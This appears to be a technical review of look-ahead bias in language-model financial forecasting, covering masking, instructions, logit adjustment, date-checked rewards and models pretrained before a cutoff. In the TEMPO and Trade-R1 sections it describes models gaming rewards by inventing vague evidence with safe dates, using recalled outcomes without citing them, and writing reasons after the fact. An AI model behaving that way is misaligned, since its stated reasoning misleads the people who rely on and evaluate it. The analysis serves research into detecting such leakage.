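Financial statements should be easier to mask than speech because they consist of standard items and figures. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev gave GPT-4 standardized statements without company names or dates and asked whether earnings would rise or fall. They reported that GPT-4 predicted the direction better than financial analysts did, and concluded that its forecasts did not come from memory of its training text.

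A test by Levy casts doubt on that conclusion. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, small changes to the figures in financial statements reduced the models' accuracy to that of random guessing. GPT-4o also did poorly at numerical tasks, so skilled analysis of the accounts is a less likely explanation for good forecasts. On this reading, the original figures identified the company. Only one company may ever have reported a particular combination of revenue, debt and inventory to the nearest million, and the altered figures no longer match anything in the training text.

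The other explanation is that altering the figures also damaged the evidence. Suppose a company's revenue rises from 100 to 103 and its costs from 95 to 97, so profit rises from 5 to 6. Increasing the latest costs by 2%, a change too small to notice, makes them 98.94 and cuts the profit to 4.06, which turns a 20% rise in profit into a 19% fall. An honest analyst who relied on the trend in profit would also do worse on the altered accounts.

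A better test would multiply every amount in a company's statements by the same number, say 1.37. Profit would then rise from 6.85 to 8.22, which is still 20%, and every margin and ratio would stay the same, but the amounts would no longer exactly match the published accounts. If accuracy still fell to chance, the model's earlier accuracy probably came from memory, although scaling would also misstate the company's size, which has some legitimate value in a forecast. If accuracy held up, the model would probably be using the ratios, though it could in principle still recognize the company from them.

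Levy's result gives good reason to doubt that removing names and dates from accounts makes them anonymous. It is weaker evidence that the original forecasts came from memory, since damaged evidence and poor arithmetic could both contribute to the fall in accuracy. A developer who rewards earnings forecasts could also use uniform scaling during training, with a different factor for each case. This takes almost no work and prevents the model from using exact figures to recall the outcome.

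### Masking for trading agents

It is harder to hide a company's identity from an agent that can search for data and choose its own trades, because a tool may return the names that the prompt conceals. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces KTD-FIN, a benchmark that handles this problem for the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index. In its four settings, the agent sees both the stock code and the date, only the code, only the date, or neither.

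In the fully masked setting, the agent sees names like "asset_0042" and dates like "day_+12". If it asks for the price history of asset_0042, the software translates the alias into the real stock code, retrieves the data, and restores the aliases before the agent sees the result. Aliases stay the same during one run and change between runs. The agent gets only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, with no news or company accounts. These numbers keep their original values.

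Masking clearly changed the agent's reasoning. With real codes, the model Step-3.5-Flash justified buying the distiller Kweichow Moutai by calling it a "liquor leader", which it could not have learned from prices. With aliases, it cited only returns, volatility and rankings. Recognizing the brands did not improve its results. In one test without market data, it still traded when given real stock codes and had a median return of −0.16%, compared with exactly zero when masking led it to hold cash. Nine of the ten test periods were at least partly before its cutoff, so this is modest evidence that it remembered the companies but little of use about their later prices.

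Three other models, with access to data tools, did slightly worse when masked. Median returns over test periods of about 43 trading days fell from −0.15% to −1.43% for GPT-5.5, from −2.97% to −4.07% for Doubao-Seed-2.0 and from −0.40% to −1.44% for Claude Opus 4.7. Masking could have lowered returns by blocking the models' use of memory or by removing useful context, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

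To check the masking, Zhu and colleagues gave ten models 200 masked combinations of stock and date and asked each to identify them. Some of the results were:

| Model | Stock among its five guesses | Date within 7 trading days | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 6.4% | 16.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.6% | 14.7% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.5% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
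| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Random guessing | 1.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

No model managed both in more than 1.5% of cases, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the masking effectively cuts the agent off from its memory. That conclusion seems fair for the price of a particular stock on a particular day, but the dates are less well hidden. GLM-5.1 guessed the date to within seven trading days about eight times as often as random guessing would. The trading prompt also includes how far the CSI 300 has moved since the start of the run, a further clue to the date that the check does not appear to have included.

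Recognizing the date can help a model even if it can't identify the company. One of the test periods runs from 9 September to 15 November 2024, when the index rose 24.3%. A model that recognized this period could have profited from buying almost any share. If nine in ten shares rose, a forecast of 0.9 for every share would improve the average Brier score by 0.16 compared with a forecast of 0.5.

KTD-FIN evaluates models but does not train them. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes BlindTrade, a system that does use a reward for training. It replaces the names of S&P 500 companies, their products and their executives, so that Apple becomes "STOCK_0026". Four agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judge each stock's momentum, news, risk and chances of a reversal. A separate network combines their scores and written reasoning into a forecast for each stock,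 and a policy network decides how much of the portfolio to put into each.

The reward is based on the portfolio's return relative to its volatility, minus trading costs, and it updates only the policy network. Gemini's parameters never change, so training cannot strengthen its memorization the way GRPO can strengthen a language model's. But if Gemini's scores for 2020 to 2024 draw on memorized information, they will be more reliable in training than in later use, and the policy will learn to rely on them too much.

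BlindTrade's masking does not rule this out, because the agents' prompts state the date. The risk agent also receives a description of current market conditions. If the prompt gives the date as March 2020, a model can use what it memorized about later market movements even without company names. The prompts include an instruction to ignore later information, but this does not remove that information from the model.

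From January to 1 August 2025, BlindTrade returned 32.2% on average over 20 training runs, compared with 8.5% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.40, and the fund's was 0.64. In a longer test, with training data that ended in 2023, it did well in 2025 but badly in 2024, when its Sharpe ratio was 0.34 and the fund's was 1.70. Over the two years combined, it trailed the fund.

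To test for leakage, Jeon and Lee shuffled the forecasts among the stocks, and the forecasts' small correlation with later returns disappeared. The forecasts therefore contained information about the stocks, but that information could have come from remembered outcomes, because shuffling would remove a correlation based on memory as well as one based on legitimate signals. They acknowledge that they did not compare the system with an unmasked version, so readers can infer little from its results about what the masking achieved.

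### What a masked reward can still pay for

KTD-FIN trains no model, and BlindTrade's reward updates only the policy network, so neither shows what happens when a reward on masked cases updates the language model itself. The arithmetic of GRPO suggests that masking could make matters worse for some questions.

The Kodak question doesn't change the model if all eight rollouts recall the outcome when the prompt includes the company's name. If the developer masks the name and two rollouts still work out that the company is Kodak, the update rewards the model for identifying it. By contrast, if half the rollouts recall an outcome without masking and masking reduces that to one in eight, the total positive advantage falls from 4.00 to 2.65.

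Identification therefore has to be very rare to stop being a problem. The highest joint rate in KTD-FIN's check was 1.5%. If each rollout independently identified the case at that rate, about 11% of groups of eight would include at least one that did. At 41%, GPT-4o's rate for calls by medium-sized companies, almost every group would. In practice, fewer groups would be affected because successful identifications will cluster on the easier cases. Identifying the company also helps a rollout only if the model remembers the outcome.

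A model can sometimes recall an outcome without identifying the company. A masked report from a regional bank in early 2023 might mention rising interest rates and large uninsured deposits. A model could recognize the period and the industry, recall that several such banks failed that spring, and forecast a fall in the share price. Subtracting the market's return from the reward, as *FinSMART* does, would not remove this advantage, because bank shares fell relative to the market.

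Zhu and colleagues evaluate their agents with a more detailed adjustment, which splits each portfolio's return into a part common to all stocks, a part due to nine characteristics such as momentum and volatility, and a remainder from choosing individual stocks. From January 2024 to April 2026, Qwen3.6-Plus gained 70.3% on average, of which 41.8 points came from the common part, 29.2 from the nine characteristics and −0.7 from stock choice. Using only the remainder as a reward would avoid rewarding the model for remembering that the market rose. But none of the nine characteristics is an industry, so a model that traded on its memory of a banking crisis would still be credited with skill in choosing stocks.

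A model can also recognize a case from the shape of its price history. Dividing all prices by the first one hides their level but leaves every daily return unchanged, and very few large companies have tripled in a day as Kodak did. Rounding the returns or adding noise would make the case harder to recognize, but it would also obscure the patterns that a trading model is supposed to learn from.

Masking the borrower's name achieves little with household loans, because the model is unlikely to have memorized individual borrowers. The date matters more. Suppose a forecaster without hindsight would have put the default risk on some mortgages at 4% just before a housing crash, and 12% of them then defaulted. A model that recognizes the period and forecasts 12% improves the average Brier score by 0.08², or 0.0064. The interest rate, loan size and local house price may be enough to reveal the year.

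Whether GRPO reinforces this kind of memory depends on whether it divides by the standard deviation. If some rollouts forecast 4% and others 12%, the lower forecast scores slightly better on the 88% of loans that are repaid, and the higher forecast scores much better on the defaults. The division makes these small and large differences count equally, so training favours 4%. Without it, the large differences on the defaults outweigh the small ones, and training favours 12%. A developer who removes the division to get better-calibrated forecasts would therefore also start rewarding the model for remembering the crash.

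Checking the masking before training is not enough, because training on masked cases can still reward the model for identifying them. The model may get better at recognizing companies and dates as training proceeds, and masking that was revised only until an older model failed to identify the cases does not protect against that. Developers should ask the model being trained to identify a sample of the masked cases at regular intervals. Checking the date and industry separately from the company's name would also show whether the model has learned to recognize a crisis without knowing whose accounts it is reading.

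## Discouraging the use of later knowledge

Unlike masking, some remedies leave the company and the date in the prompt and discourage the model from using information about later events. They range from a one-sentence instruction to a training reward that penalizes leaked evidence.

### Instructions

The simplest method is to state the as-of date and instruct the model to use nothing later. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with questions about GDP growth, instructing it to ignore everything after 2010. It scored 97.6% on dates before that limit and 98.0% on dates after it. On dates after its training cutoff of October 2023, it scored 40%, though this figure is imprecise because few GDP figures had come out since then. If the instruction had worked, accuracy would have fallen sharply after 2010, but it did not fall.

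Asking for a single past figure may be an unusually hard test of whether a model follows an instruction to ignore later knowledge, because the question prompts it to state the figure. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) tested instructions on a task closer to forecasting, in which eleven open-weight models read summaries of past prices and traded a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The researchers replaced the standard prompt's warning against using later information with a firmer one. The Sharpe ratio for 2010 to 2020 rose for seven of the eleven models, whereas it should have fallen if the new wording had suppressed helpful memories.

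Li and colleagues also ranked the models by their results for 2010 to 2020 and for 2025, which is after all the training cutoffs. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The firmer instruction lowered the correlation from 0.779 to 0.482, so the historical test predicted performance on unseen dates less well. Each model ran only once under each condition, so some of the changes are probably noise, but the results give no evidence that the instruction worked.

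Training could also make the model less likely to obey an instruction to ignore later knowledge. If some rollouts obey it and others recall the outcome, GRPO reinforces the ones that disobey, because their forecasts score better.

### Adjusting the probabilities

Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A developer with access to the logits can change them before the model chooses. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, do this with two small models. They fine-tune one on the information to be forgotten and the other on information to be retained, and at each step they compute

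adjusted logit = large model's logit + *α* × (retain model's logit − forget model's logit)

This adjustment makes a token less likely when the forget model gives it a higher probability than the retain model does. Suppose the large model gives "rose" a probability of 95% and "fell" 5%, or odds of 19 to 1. The forget model gives "rose" 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and the retain model gives it 50%. With *α* at 1, the adjusted odds are 19 to 9, and the probability of "rose" falls to 68%. With *α* at 1.5, it falls to 41%, so "fell" becomes more likely. The right value of *α* depends on how much of the original 95% came from memory, which the developer does not know.

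Merchant and Levy also tried a blunter rule that forbids the tokens on which the two small models differ most. They tested both rules on company mergers that Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, had memorized. Both rules significantly reduced its recall of the mergers it was meant to forget and almost fully preserved its score on a test of general knowledge.

This is good evidence that the method can suppress a list of known facts. Removing everything after a date takes more work, because someone must collect the later information and train the small models on it. Guo and colleagues' training questions run from 2011 to 2023, and a single pair of small models would not work for all of them, since a fact from 2015 is legitimate evidence for a 2018 question but leakage for a 2012 one. The method is also sensitive to format. Merchant and Levy warn that if the small models predict a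 ticker symbol where the large model is about to write a company's name, the difference between the small models' logits may be mostly noise.

Li and colleagues' method, FinCAD, needs no extra models. It runs the same model on two prompts. One contains the financial data, and the other leaves the data out and urges the model to recall what happened. The adjusted logit is

(1 + *α*) × logit with the data − *α* × logit from the memory prompt

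An automated search for the memory prompt tests different wordings and keeps the one that best retrieves the direction of share price moves between 2005 and 2015. The strength of the subtraction, *α*, varies by company and date. Before each decision, the software has the model complete a sentence about how the share moved after that date, and measures how strongly it favours "up" or "down". The software subtracts more when the model is more confident than usual for that company, and when its confidence varies a lot from date to date. Sudden confidence about one quarter looks more like a memory than steady confidence in Nvidia, which may only reflect a belief that Nvidia is a strong company.

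With FinCAD, the portfolios that Qwen2.5-14B managed in five large US stocks from 2010 to 2020 ended 45.4% smaller on average. In 2025, FinCAD didn't change the final value of three of the five portfolios and slightly increased that of the other two. Li and colleagues interpret the difference between the two periods as a correction for memory, but they call the correction partial and say they cannot determine how much of any change was due to memory.

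The 45.4% may well overstate the effect of later knowledge. Even without FinCAD, the model made less money on all five stocks than an investor who bought them in 2010 and held them. The shares rose so much over the decade that almost anything that made the model buy less would have reduced its returns. The results for 2025 do not rule this out, because *α* averaged only 0.16 then, compared with 1.06 for the earlier period, and FinCAD rarely intervened. A comparison with random adjustments of the same size would have helped. The ranking of the eleven models gives some independent support, since its correlation with the 2025 ranking rose from 0.779 to 0.846, but the improvement disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is left out.

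FinCAD's formula could also make probability forecasts overconfident. Suppose that the model's log-odds (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)) with the data are *E* + *vM*, where *E* comes from the evidence, *M* from memory and *v* is the weight on memory. If the memory prompt gives exactly *M*, the adjusted log-odds are

(1 + *α*)*E* + (*v*(1 + *α*) − *α*)*M*

The memory cancels when *α* = *v*/(1 − *v*), but this multiplies the evidence by 1/(1 − *v*). When *v* is 0.5, a forecast of 60% based on the evidence alone becomes 69%. This hardly matters for a decision to buy or sell, but a reward based on the Brier score would penalize the inflated forecast.

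Neither team trained a model with its adjustment applied. A developer who did so would compute the reward from the adjusted forecast but update the underlying model. If the adjustment stayed fixed, the model could probably learn to offset it by becoming more confident in memorized outcomes, until the adjusted forecast reflected them again.

### Checking the date of each claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, filter the model's stated evidence instead of its probabilities. In their system, TimeSPEC, the model first searches for older material and drafts a forecast with reasons. A supervising model splits the reasons into individual claims. It accepts definitions and general background, rejects statements of the outcome, and searches for the date each remaining claim became public. If any claim fails, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which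 is checked in the same way. The final forecast is produced using only the question and the surviving claims.

They also measure how much each claim influenced the forecast, by having the model forecast from different subsets of the claims and comparing the results. The leakage rate is the share of the total influence that comes from claims dated after the as-of date, so a late claim that doesn't change the forecast doesn't raise the rate.

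In one test, Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-35B to take the date as 1 December 2019 and rank five companies from the same sector by their share returns from December 2019 to June 2020. When the model was only instructed to ignore later information, the leakage rate was 26.0% and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true ones. TimeSPEC reduced these figures to 12.2% and 0.23. Zhang and colleagues say the lower correlation is what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic.

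The fall in the correlation need not equal the amount of contamination, because rejecting claims can remove useful evidence along with memory. Memory may also account for some of the remaining correlation of 0.23. Unchecked knowledge could still influence the final forecast, since a language model writes it and the model's parameters store what happened in 2020. Zhang and colleagues argue that this cannot happen because the last prompt contains only approved claims, but nothing except an instruction restricts the model to those claims. Asking the model to review its own draft, with no search or outside supervisor, worked about as well on this task, with a leakage rate of 10.3% and a correlation of 0.20.

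### A reward for dated evidence

TimeSPEC leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it has to repeat its checks for every forecast. Zhang and Stadie (2026), two of its three developers, then built the date check into the reward in *TEMPO*. They argue that a model only needs to learn which evidence each as-of date allows and doesn't need to forget later events.

In TEMPO's format, the model first reasons freely and then gives a structured answer with a list of claims as evidence, a paragraph of reasoning that cites the list, and a forecast. Each claim on the list must include the date it became public. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, corrects implausible dates. For example, if results for the whole of 2019 were dated November 2019, it would replace that date with a later one, because the year had not ended. A claim counts as leaked if its corrected date falls after the as-of date. A claim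 with no date counts as clean.

For each question the model produces twelve rollouts. If even one of them contains a leaked claim, accuracy does not count for the whole group, and each rollout earns

*r* = exp(−0.5 × number of leaked claims)

A clean rollout gets a reward of 1, one with a single leaked claim gets 0.61, and one with five gets 0.08. Clean rollouts that list and cite enough evidence also get small bonuses. Ignoring the bonuses, if eleven rollouts in a group are clean and the twelfth contains a single leaked claim, GRPO gives the leaking rollout an advantage of −3.32 and each of the others +0.30. This is true even if the leaking rollout made the best forecast.

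Accuracy earns a reward only when all twelve rollouts in a group are clean, which can be rare early in training. If each rollout independently has a 10% chance of containing a leaked claim, only 28% of groups are clean, compared with 89% when the chance is 1%. Training therefore shifts from removing leaked claims to improving forecasts without a preset schedule. On stock questions, the share of clean groups rose from 62.5% to 100% for Qwen3-30B and from 12.5% to 96.2% for the newer Qwen3.5-35B.

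The alternative would be a weighted sum of a leakage score and an accuracy score, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the most influence to whichever score varies more. If accuracy varies more, a rollout can gain by leaking. Zhang and Stadie started with a weighted sum, which failed in a different way. The model learned to invent vague evidence with safe dates, and within 50 steps the share of evidence that it cited in its reasoning fell from 88% to 53%.

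They responded by multiplying the accuracy reward by three factors, which fall below 1 if the model lists fewer than eight items of evidence, cites only some of them or writes fewer than 120 words of reasoning. A forecast with an accuracy reward of 0.8 but only four items, all cited in reasoning of at least 120 words, therefore receives 0.4. This stopped the answers from shrinking, but neither the factors nor the date check tests whether the evidence is true. In one published example from late 2019, the oil company Occidental's quarterly revenue fell by 14% according to the untrained model's answer and rose by 10% according to the trained model's. At least one of these figures must be wrong, but both count as clean.

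Zhang and Stadie also prove, under some technical assumptions, that training reduces leakage, measured as the expected number of claims that the check flags. The result does not cover later knowledge that the model uses without stating it.

### What the stock rankings show

For the stock questions, the models again had to rank five companies from one sector by six-month return. Training used 1,200 questions from four half-year periods between July 2020 and June 2024. The test used 100 questions about December 2019 to June 2020, the same months used in the TimeSPEC experiment. As a control, Zhang and Stadie gave the untrained models 100 questions about February and March 2026, after both models' training cutoffs.

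The reported scores range from 0 to 1 and are calculated as (correlation + 1)/2. The table shows them converted back to average rank correlations, so random rankings would score about 0.

| Model | Method | Test period | Claims leaked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Instruction only | Early 2020 | 5.4% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-30B | TimeSPEC | Early 2020 | 1.7% | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-30B | TEMPO | Early 2020 | 2.5% | 0.25 |
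| Qwen3-30B | Instruction only | Early 2026 | 0.7% | −0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Instruction only | Early 2020 | 12.7% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | TimeSPEC | Early 2020 | 1.5% | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | TEMPO | Early 2020 | 2.4% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Instruction only | Early 2026 | 0.2% | −0.01 |

TEMPO changed what the models cite. Leaked claims fell from 5.4% to 2.5% for the older model and from 12.7% to 2.4% for the newer one. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the trained models make genuine predictions from legitimate evidence, because they score 27% to 31% higher than the control on early 2020.

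The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the two sides differ in more than training. A trained model answers questions about a period it may remember, while an untrained model answers questions about one it cannot. The control also covers only two months, so its returns were apparently measured over a much shorter time. The trained models did not answer the 2026 questions, although these were ready and the test would have taken little extra work. If the trained Qwen3-30B had reached a correlation of 0.25 on them, the evidence of real skill would be far stronger.

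Other results in the same paper make a general gain in skill unlikely. Zhang and Stadie also tracked the models on validation questions held out from the training data, and therefore from the same periods. During training, Qwen3-30B's correlation on these questions went from −0.03 to −0.01, and Qwen3.5-35B's from 0.12 to 0.10. Whatever produced Qwen3-30B's correlation of 0.25 on early 2020 did not help it on the periods it was trained on.

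One possible explanation is uncited recall, because the date check covers only the list of evidence and not the free reasoning before it. A rollout could recall that cruise lines stopped sailing in 2020, list only company accounts from 2019, rank the cruise line last, and still count as clean. If all twelve rollouts counted as clean and two used such a memory to earn a higher reward than the other ten, which all earned the same, those two would have advantages of +2.24 and the rest −0.45. Training would then discourage the model from citing what it remembers but still reinforce its use of the memory.

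This is an inference from how the reward works, and Zhang and Stadie do not test for it. The flat validation scores are some evidence against a strong effect, because a model that had learned to use its memories without stating them should have done better on the validation questions too. Training may simply have left existing recall in place. In the TimeSPEC paper, Zhang, Chen and Stadie wrote that a model ranking these stocks well over the same months was probably drawing on later knowledge, since nobody in December 2019 could have foreseen the pandemic. The same reasoning should apply to the 0.25.

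The result could also have a cause other than memory or skill. The questions all cover the same six months, so they are not independent. If they were, the average correlation for random rankings of five companies over 100 questions would have a standard error of 0.05, and 0.25 would be very unlikely to be chance. A model that always ranked large companies with little debt first might have done well in a crash without remembering or foreseeing it. TEMPO's training could have encouraged this habit, because all its rewards came from periods after the test.

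The leakage rate is hard to interpret because a model may have invented a claim about a later date rather than remembered it. In one example, the untrained model lists closing prices for five energy companies on 29 May 2020. Zhang and Stadie describe these as the actual prices, but by these figures all five companies gained between 4% and 8% since November, through the start of the pandemic. Ranking the companies by these prices gives a correlation of −0.1 with the true order. The model almost certainly invented the prices. Before training, 37.2% of Qwen3-30B's claims on the validation questions counted as leaked, yet its rankings were no better than random, so it probably invented many of those claims too. Teaching a model not to make up future prices is useful, but it removes no look-ahead bias if the prices were wrong.

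Zhang and Stadie also tested predictions of athletes' salaries, where the validation scores did improve, from 0.634 to 0.687 for the older model and from 0.536 to 0.686 for the newer one. Past performance and comparable contracts are good evidence of a salary, so the models may have learned to use them better. But these contracts were also signed before the training cutoffs, so uncited recall could have contributed here too.

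### A reward for reasoning that follows from the evidence

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from Trading-R1, checks whether the evidence, the reasoning and the decision are consistent with one another. The researchers wanted to stop a model from learning during training which shares had done well and then making up reasons to buy them. They trained Qwen3-8B to pick Chinese stocks from a daily news summary. The return *r* is how much the chosen portfolio outperformed the CSI 300 index over the next ten days.

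The summaries are long, about 30,000 tokens, so the software first extracts the passages that mention the chosen stocks and most resemble the model's answer. A judge model then gives three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the passages support the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the passages support the decision. Their average is *s*. One version of the reward is simply *r* + 2*s*. The other multiplies the two:

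reward = *r* × (0.5 + *s*) if *r* is positive, and *r* × (2 − *s*) otherwise

A gain of 8% receives a reward of 10.4 when the consistency score is 0.8, but only 5.6 when it is 0.2. After a loss of 4%, well-supported reasoning reduces the penalty, from −7.2 at a score of 0.2 to −4.4 at 0.9. Sun and colleagues report that the multiplicative version had the highest consistency scores and transferred best to US stocks. The test ran from July to October 2025, after Qwen3's release, so its outcomes cannot have been in the pretraining data.

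The training outcomes are less secure against look-ahead bias because they run from July 2024 to June 2025, and about ten of those twelve months came before the release. Sun and colleagues say that splitting the data by date prevents this bias, but the split only separates training from testing.

They defend the reward by arguing that the reasoning will not be able to justify a profit that comes from luck, so *s* will be low. This is less plausible for a remembered profit. A model that picks a share because it remembers the rise can look for reasons afterwards, and a long news summary will often contain something favourable about a company whose shares are about to do well. The reasoning can then cite real passages and lead logically to the decision, which is all that the three scores measure. Choosing passages that resemble the model's answer makes this easier still, because the judge may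 never see unfavourable news. The judge may also favour the correct decision if its training text covers the period.

In the example above, a model could recall the 8% gain equally well in two rollouts, yet receive a reward of 10.4 in the one where it gives a good argument and 5.6 in the one where it doesn't. A rollout with excellent reasoning that doesn't use later knowledge, and whose pick gained 1%, receives 1.4. The reward therefore favours recall, even without a good argument, over sound judgment with an ordinary result.

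The consistency score should work better when the available evidence does not support the model's decision or supports the opposite one. Before a surprise takeover bid, for example, the news may contain nothing that justifies buying the target, so a rollout that relies on later knowledge of the bid would receive a low score unless it included made-up support. A developer could extend this protection by also having the judge score the best argument for the opposite decision, based on all the news about the company. If both arguments score equally well, the evidence did not settle the question, and a high consistency score does not show that the model judged it correctly.

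## Models pretrained only on text from before a date

A dated model is pretrained only on text available by a stated date, so its parameters don't contain later outcomes. If every training question has an as-of date after that cutoff, the model cannot earn reward by recalling outcomes from pretraining. Masking and date checks, by contrast, leave the outcomes in the parameters and are meant to keep the model from using them.

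Later text has to be kept out of pretraining from the start, because further training on older text does not fully remove what a model has learned from it. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) took a model that had read text up to 2022 and trained it further on 1 billion tokens from earlier years. They then measured its perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model, on the names of 310 national leaders. For dates two years before the leaders took office, the retrained models still had lower perplexity on the names than models that had never read later text. They also had lower perplexity on "COVID-19" for dates before the pandemic.

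### Building a dated model

The developer first needs a reliable date for every document. Drinkall and colleagues used news articles and Wikipedia, whose revision history let them rebuild each page as it stood on 31 December of each year. Most web pages have no such history, so *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the date when Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, downloaded each page. A page downloaded in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but this error is harmless because the downloaded copy cannot contain anything written later.

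Publication dates are riskier, since someone may have edited a 2012 page years later. Even professional databases have this problem. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (Brini, 2026) trains encoders (models that turn text into vectors for search and forecasting) on call transcripts that the data provider revises for weeks after each call. Versions from after the cutoff made up 6.68% of the available transcripts for the 2010 encoder and at most 1.39% for later encoders. These revisions probably leaked little, because the calls were already public.

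The developer can then train a new model for each cutoff, as Drinkall and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both did, or train one model on text in date order and save copies along the way. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, took the second approach with ChronoBERT, an encoder, and ChronoGPT, which generates text. They first trained each model on text up to 1999, then updated it one year of text at a time. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a larger model, PIT-4B, in a single run and saved a checkpoint at the end of each year.

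| Family | Parameters | Cutoffs | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Machine GPT | 117 million | 2011–2022 | New model each year, 2.5 billion tokens each |
| ChronoBERT | 149 million | 1999–2024 | Yearly updates, 460 to 525 billion tokens in total |
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | 1999–2024 | Yearly updates, 70 billion tokens for the base |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 2013–2024 | New model each year, about 100 billion tokens each |
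| PIT-4B | 4.2 billion | 2013–2024 | One run, 1 trillion tokens in total |

Updating a model takes less compute, but the later model has then trained for longer as well as on later text. To separate the two effects, Brini trained some encoders for the same extra time on text already used in their training. This didn't improve their search results for earlier quarters, but training on later text did.

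The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can also carry later information. Brini fitted his on calls up to 2010 and made every digit a separate token. If he had not split numbers into digits, 2008 and 2015 would have been single tokens, while 2019 and 2024 would have taken two, so an encoder could have used the difference to identify the period. PIT-4B's vocabulary of 50,304 tokens suggests that it uses the tokenizer of GPT-2, which OpenAI fitted on web pages from as late as 2017. This leak is probably small, because a token for a name gives a model no information about what happened to the person or company with that name.

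Instruction data are a more serious risk. After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions using example requests and answers, most of which were written by people or models with modern knowledge. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 screen the examples and kept only those it classified with full confidence as containing nothing from after 1999. If the screening worked, the remaining examples, about 425,000, are safe for every ChronoGPT cutoff.

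Kelly and colleagues used a looser filter. It kept examples that would not go out of date, and its instructions gave "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as one to keep. React 18, a version of a programming tool, was released in 2022, but their earliest model is dated 2013. Facts about software will rarely help a model predict a share price, but the same rule can let in other facts that remain true but were not yet known at the model's date.

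Yan and colleagues instead used a modern model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to turn documents from each year's training text into new question-and-answer pairs. Each pair could contain only words from its source document and a fixed list of connecting words. A script rejected any pair that broke this rule, which left about 60,000 pairs per year. This should keep out nearly all later facts, but it doesn't control which questions the model generated, so the examples could still favour subjects that became important later.

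### Checking the cutoff

He et al. tested ChronoGPT by giving it a list of US presidents and asking for the next one. Across 26 yearly versions, all 73 answers about elections after a version's cutoff were wrong. However, 16 of the 83 answers about earlier elections were also wrong, and the version dated 2020 answered "George W." for the president who took office in 2009. Some of the wrong answers about later elections may therefore reflect the model's limited ability rather than the absence of later text from its training data.

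Yan and colleagues measured DatedGPT's perplexity on news headlines about listed companies from each quarter between 2013 and 2024. For the version dated 2020, perplexity relative to the rest of the period began to rise around the cutoff and kept rising, and the versions for other years showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the models were not trained on large amounts of later text, but an average over many headlines would not reveal a few misdated pages about one company.

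### The headline test

Yan and colleagues then measured how much later text helps a model predict returns. They gave DatedGPT, ChronoGPT and PIT-4B the same task, using 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024, each about one company on one day. As in Gao and colleagues' headline test, they used a regression to relate the model's rating of each headline (+1 for good news, −1 for bad news, 0 otherwise) to the next day's return.

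The clean version of the test scored each year's headlines with the model whose training text stopped at the end of the previous year, so the 2018 model scored the 2019 headlines. The other version used the 2024 model for every year. The effects below are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of next-day return for a one-standard-deviation increase in the model's score. The Sharpe ratios are for portfolios that bought shares with good headlines and sold short those with bad ones.

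| Model | Effect, clean | Effect, 2024 model | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, 2024 model | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 1.27 | 7.7 |
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 | 26.4 |
| PIT-4B, base | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 | 40.1 |
| PIT-4B, instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 | 12.2 |
| ChronoGPT, base | Not significant | Not significant | 0.18 | 0.18 | Not significant |
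| ChronoGPT, instruction-tuned | 5.8 | Not significant | 0.59 | 1.22 | Not significant |

The premium in the last column comes from a separate regression. If *s*ᶠ is the clean reading and *s*ᵇ the 2024 model's reading of the same headline, the regression is

return = *β*₁*s*ᶠ + *β*₂(*s*ᵇ − *s*ᶠ) + company and date effects + error

A positive *β*₂ means that the 2024 model's reading predicts returns beyond what the clean reading predicts. For the instruction-tuned DatedGPT, *β*₂ is 0.472 percentage points, and the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.56. Their product is the premium of 26.4 basis points (t = 10.65).

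The direct comparison is between 28.3 and 33.0, an increase of 4.7 basis points, or 17%. The 26.4 basis point figure does not measure how much later text inflated the result.

The premium also partly reflects differences between the two models' errors, not just foresight. Rearranging the regression shows that *β*₂ is the weight on the 2024 model's reading when both readings are used together to predict the return. If two models with no later knowledge made different mistakes on the same headlines, both readings would receive positive weight, because each would correct some of the other's errors. The test would then show a premium for whichever model the researcher called look-ahead biased.

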